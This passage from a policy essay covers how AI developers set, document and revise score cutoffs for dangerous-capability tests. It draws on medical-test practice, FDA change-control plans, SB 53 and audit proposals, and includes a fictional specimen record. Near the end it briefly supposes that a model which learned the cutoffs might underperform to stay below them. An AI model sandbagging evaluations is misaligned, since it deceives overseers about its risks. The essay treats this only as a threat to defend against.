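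Researchers can easily mistake this instability for a real difference between groups of patients. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended their own cutoff for the people they had studied. A developer that adjusted its cutoff for each new kind of model after testing only a few examples could make the same mistake.

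Researchers who have no existing cutoff can choose one on a first sample and measure its accuracy on a second, as Fujirebio did with its Alzheimer's test. They can also assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, which makes the cutoff depend less on chance gaps between scores. Leeflang and colleagues found that methods using such an assumption reduced the bias but did worse when the assumption was wrong. An AI developer with very few models would have to rely heavily on such assumptions, so it should write them down.

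### Agreeing on changes in advance

A cutoff fixed in advance will still have to change when graders, elicitation or threats change. The US FDA faces a similar problem with medical AI, which companies often retrain on new data. A significant change normally needs fresh authorization, but under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA authorizes certain changes in advance, so the company can make them without applying again.

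According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts. The first describes each change the company intends to make. The second sets out the data, the tests and the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same structure.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company wants to retrain the software behind an alarm for intensive-care patients so that it gives fewer false alarms. The company specifies in its plan how much sensitivity the new version may lose. If false alarms fall and sensitivity stays within that margin, the company can release the update. Otherwise, it must record the failure and abandon the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

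The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the original alarm catches 90% of emergencies, each update lowers that by 2 points, and the company accepts a drop of up to 3 points. If the company compared each update only with the previous version, it would approve them all, and after five updates the alarm would catch 80%. If it also compared them with the original, it would reject the second update for being 4 points worse. The same precaution would help with DeepSeek's release tiers.

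In another example, a company makes a change its plan covers but checks the result against a different reference standard from the one it promised. The FDA would require a new application. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it promised an uplift trial to resolve a gray-zone score and then asked a panel of experts instead.

The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles written with the Canadian and British regulators, says that a plan for changing a device can include ways to detect and reverse changes that don't work. An AI developer could write a similar plan for changes to its tests. It could say, for example, that whenever the developer replaces the grader, it will score 300 stored answers with the old and new graders and move the cutoffs by the average difference. The developer would then not have to choose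 the size of the adjustment after seeing a new model's score.

The comparison is weaker on enforcement. The FDA reviews the plan, generally has to review any change to it, and can take legal action against a company that departs from it. An AI developer would usually write and approve its own plan.

### What AI rules require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework for their most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law aims to make it clearer how developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025).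 A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

These duties cover thresholds stated in words better than they cover cutoffs. A developer could describe how it sets its thresholds without saying what score counts as positive on any test. It can also justify a change after the change has taken effect. METR's sample policy requires approval at least two weeks before a change, which better protects against changes made to suit a particular model.

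Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do, explaining how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and including a safety margin. When they update their frameworks, they record what changed and why, with a version number and date. They give these documents to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

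*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policies. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check what they say. The report finds that the state will need a stronger system for evaluating models. According to the report, how detailed the frameworks should be is one of the early choices likely to shape California's approach for years. New York and Illinois have drawn on the law for similar frameworks of their own, so a low standard of detail in California could spread. Asking for cutoffs would be a modest addition, since a developer that uses them already has the numbers.

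Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. The researchers warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

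Auditors could also choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that independent bodies should help set thresholds as well as test models against them. This would reduce the conflict of interest when a company sets the cutoff for a product it wants to sell. But outsiders may not know a test as well as the people who built it, so it might work better for the company to propose a cutoff that an auditor can reject.

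### Can a number last long enough to be useful?

Gekker and colleagues want experts to set capability thresholds at the design stage, and they give three requirements for a threshold. Evaluators must be able to measure it fairly easily, there must be good reason to think that a model reaching it makes the threat more likely, and experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed it.

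A threshold worded as "significantly help" describes the danger well, but experts can disagree about whether the same results show significant help. A cutoff such as the 22.1% on Anthropic's image questions is easy to measure and agree on, but passing it is weak evidence of danger. A record should therefore include the worded threshold, the cutoff, and the argument that connects them.

The main objection to fixing a number early is that models change too fast for it to stay useful. OpenAI has already retired two cybersecurity tests because its models had saturated them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem for lawmakers, who may entrench a policy that doesn't work if they act too soon, but leave society exposed if they wait.

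This is a good argument against permanent cutoffs, but a cutoff has to hold only until the developer has finished judging the models it was written for. In Gekker and colleagues' hypothetical case, the decision-maker cares only about systems from the coming year. A developer can give its cutoff an expiry date and state in advance what score would show that the test had become too easy.

A developer that finds its cutoff too strict can reasonably keep it until the next model, but one that finds it too lenient should add safeguards immediately.

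### A specimen record

The biology evaluation in the record below is fictional, as are the company and all the numbers. Harmless and dangerous models score as they do on the invented model test.

| Entry | What the record says | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model enables people with a biology degree to make a known dangerous agent that they couldn't make with the public tools of January 2026. | It names the harm and the people involved, and its fixed date means that a rival's release can't move it. |
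| Test and version | Laboratory Troubleshooting Test 2.1, with 600 private questions and version 4 of the automatic grader. | A different version or grader could put the same model on a different scale. |
| Elicitation | Testers use a copy of the model that doesn't refuse, allow web searches, and try five prompting methods on separate practice questions before using the best one. | Scores are comparable only if testers try equally hard with each model. |
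| Rule-out cutoff | 40, calculated from the costs and prevalence below. | It largely determines how many dangerous models the test misses. |
| Rule-in cutoff | 56, which about 95% of harmless models score below. | The company can check this figure on old models that have caused no serious harm. |
| Assumed costs | Missing a dangerous model is as bad as putting needless safeguards on 30 harmless ones, with a plausible range of 20 to 50. | Readers can see the value judgement behind the rule-out cutoff and disagree with it. |
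| Assumed prevalence | 20% of new models are dangerous, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%. | The company will have to recalculate the cutoff if this share rises. |
| Uncertainty | The standard error is 2 points. A result is negative only if the top of its 95% interval is below 40, and positive if the score itself is at least 56. | It settles in advance what happens to a score close to a cutoff. |
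| Action in each zone | Negative: ordinary safeguards. Gray zone: stronger safeguards, no release of weights, and an uplift trial within 90 days. Positive: stronger safeguards and no release of weights. | Nobody can negotiate the consequences after seeing the score. |
| Who decides | A committee of five, including two outsiders and nobody from the release team. It can add safeguards but can't cancel a positive result. | It keeps the decision away from people under pressure to release the model. |
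| Events that force a review | A new grader or elicitation method, a score above 90, new evidence from an uplift trial or an attack, a new service that makes an attack easier, or 12 months since the last review. | Some of these changes can make the cutoffs wrong without affecting any scores. |
| Log of changes | The date, reason and approver of each change, with earlier models' results under the old and new rules. | Readers can apply the tests for a justified revision. |

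The rule-out cutoff comes from the same formula as before:

50 + 5 × ln[(0.8/0.2) × (1/30)] ≈ 40.

Using the extremes of both ranges gives rule-out cutoffs from 35 to 46. A model that scores 30 would be below the cutoff under any of these assumptions, but whether a model that scores 42 is below it depends on which assumptions are right.

Suppose a new model scores 38, with a 95% interval of about 34 to 42. That puts it in the gray zone, so the company applies the stronger safeguards and starts the uplift trial without having to debate whether 38 is far enough below 40.

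Publishing the record would also help outsiders find mistakes. Because of the uncertainty entry, for example, a model has to score below about 36 to test negative. Among 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, this reduces misses from about 5 to 2 but puts stronger safeguards on another 124 harmless models. That is about 43 harmless models for each miss avoided, although the company recorded a miss as only 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The company might reply that it wants an extra margin because it has tested too few models to be sure what dangerous models score. If so, it should add that reason to the record.

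After two revisions, the log might look like this:

| Version | Change | Reason | Effect on four earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, March 2 | The company adopts cutoffs of 40 and 56. | First version | All four are negative. |
| 1.1, June 8 | The cutoffs fall to 37 and 53. | A new grader gives the same stored answers scores that are 3 points lower on average. | All four stay negative. |
| 1.2, September 14 | The cutoffs fall to 32 and 48. | A commercial laboratory starts selling a service that makes the hardest step easier. | One moves into the gray zone. |

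The June change only converts the cutoffs to a new scale, so the results should stay the same. The September change reflects a greater danger, and the company now has to strengthen the safeguards on a model it has already released.

The record is convincing only if outsiders can tell when the company wrote each entry. The company may have reason to keep the record private until testing is over, because a model that had learned the cutoffs in training might underperform to stay below them. In that case, it can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the record, before the test begins. Once the company releases the record, anyone can recalculate the code, and it won't match if even one digit of a cutoff has changed.
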